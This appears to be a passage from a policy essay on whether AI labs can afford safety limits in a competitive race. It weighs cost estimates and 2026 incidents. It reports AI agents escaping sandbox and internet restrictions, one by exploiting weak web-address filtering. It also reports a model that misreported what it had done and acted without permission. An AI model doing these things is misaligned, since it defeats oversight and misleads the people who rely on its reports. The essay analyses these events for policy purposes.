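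Anthropic's safety limits haven't made it lose the race so far. Karpf (2026), a critic who doesn't want the industry to regulate itself, wrote in September in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that the company was winning. But it might have been further ahead without the limits, or the limits might have been too light to matter. Amodei says the company has several times given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead for its mission, while Mowshowitz thinks its record is mixed. Anthropic's success is therefore good evidence that a company can lead with some safety limits, but not that it could lead with strict ones.

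Alexander estimated that the safety rules then under debate would add at most 1% or 2% to training costs. By the square-root rule, a company that gave up 2% of its research computing would lose about 1% of its speed, or less than four days a year. In the earlier example with level rivals, that lowers its chance of finishing first from 50% to about 48%. Losing a month lowers it to 37%. If defeat by a careful rival is worth half as much as victory, the month's delay is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of a safe technology from 60% to at least 71%. A company with close rivals can therefore take ordinary precautions, but it can rarely justify a long slowdown on its own.

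### When safety failures cost time

OpenAI's troubles in 2026 show that neglecting safety can also slow a company down. In July it halted development after the Hugging Face attack and then improved its security. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) reports that those upgrades proved insufficient. On September 20, another agent got around its internet restrictions by exploiting weak filtering in the system that looks up web addresses. *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (北京商报, 2026), an article in a Beijing business newspaper, cites OpenAI's own account that its monitoring raised an alarm within 15 minutes and that it later paused training of its newest models. Rather than resume the run in which the escape happened, OpenAI decided to start a new one with more work on alignment, so it lost at least some of the computing it had already paid for.

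Three days after announcing that pause, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. Zeff (2026) explains in the Wall Street Journal article *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done, and pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it wasn't reliable enough to release safely. Parrack estimates the total time lost to failed runs, pauses and the cancelled release at weeks to months. OpenAI stayed in the race and had released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, by November, when Sarah Wang tested it in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*.

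Anthropic also lost time. It reviewed more than 141,000 runs of its cybersecurity tests and found three cases in which its models had escaped a test environment after a partner misconfigured the network isolation. According to 北京商报, the company moved about 150 engineers to security and reliability and paused non-essential training.

Supporters of racing can fairly reply that OpenAI chose to pause, and that a company with no safety limits would have avoided some of the lost time. But whatever a company's attitude to safety, customers don't want a model that misreports its own work or uses outside services without permission, and the company will face lawsuits and regulators if its agents break into other people's computers.

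The same point gives a rough limit on the time a company can spend on prevention. If a serious failure delays the company by two months, and careful work lowers the chance of one in a given year from 80% to 30%, the company can spend a month a year on that work without falling behind on average, and any safety benefit to the rest of the world comes with no added delay.

### Whether rivals copied Anthropic

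Outside evaluators offer the clearest test of Amodei's theory of a race to the top. Anthropic promised in September to embed them, and in October announced that six METR staff had employee-like access. In mid-November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR and three other organisations. The order of events fits the theory, but OpenAI also had good reasons of its own to bring in evaluators. It had just been through two pauses and a cancelled release, and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence had called for outside audits. Embedding evaluators also does little to slow a company down. Better evidence would be a rival following Anthropic's example on a measure that slows development substantially.

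The two companies have since begun to discuss limits that would hold them back more. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (The Next Web, November 2026) describes a November 30 proposal by Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI that laboratories agree on how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only after showing adequate safeguards. The suggested measure is perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text.

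Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. Limiting perplexity alone would also push laboratories toward reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding success at tasks and can make them more capable without much improving their predictions of text. The companies could therefore keep racing just as hard by another route.

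Neither company has given up anything under such an agreement yet. But the prediction that rivals will never slow down seems less certain now that the two leading American laboratories are arguing about how to measure a limit.

For a single laboratory, the all-or-nothing claim is wrong about precautions that take a few days a year or prevent longer delays than they cause, and mostly right about a long slowdown that no rival joins. A company that wants to go much slower should press for a common rule. It would be right to drop safety altogether only if its rivals were level with it and wouldn't respond to restraint, a lead of weeks would be permanent, and losing to another American company would be far worse than a disaster. It is hard to believe that losing would be that much worse in a race between Anthropic and OpenAI.
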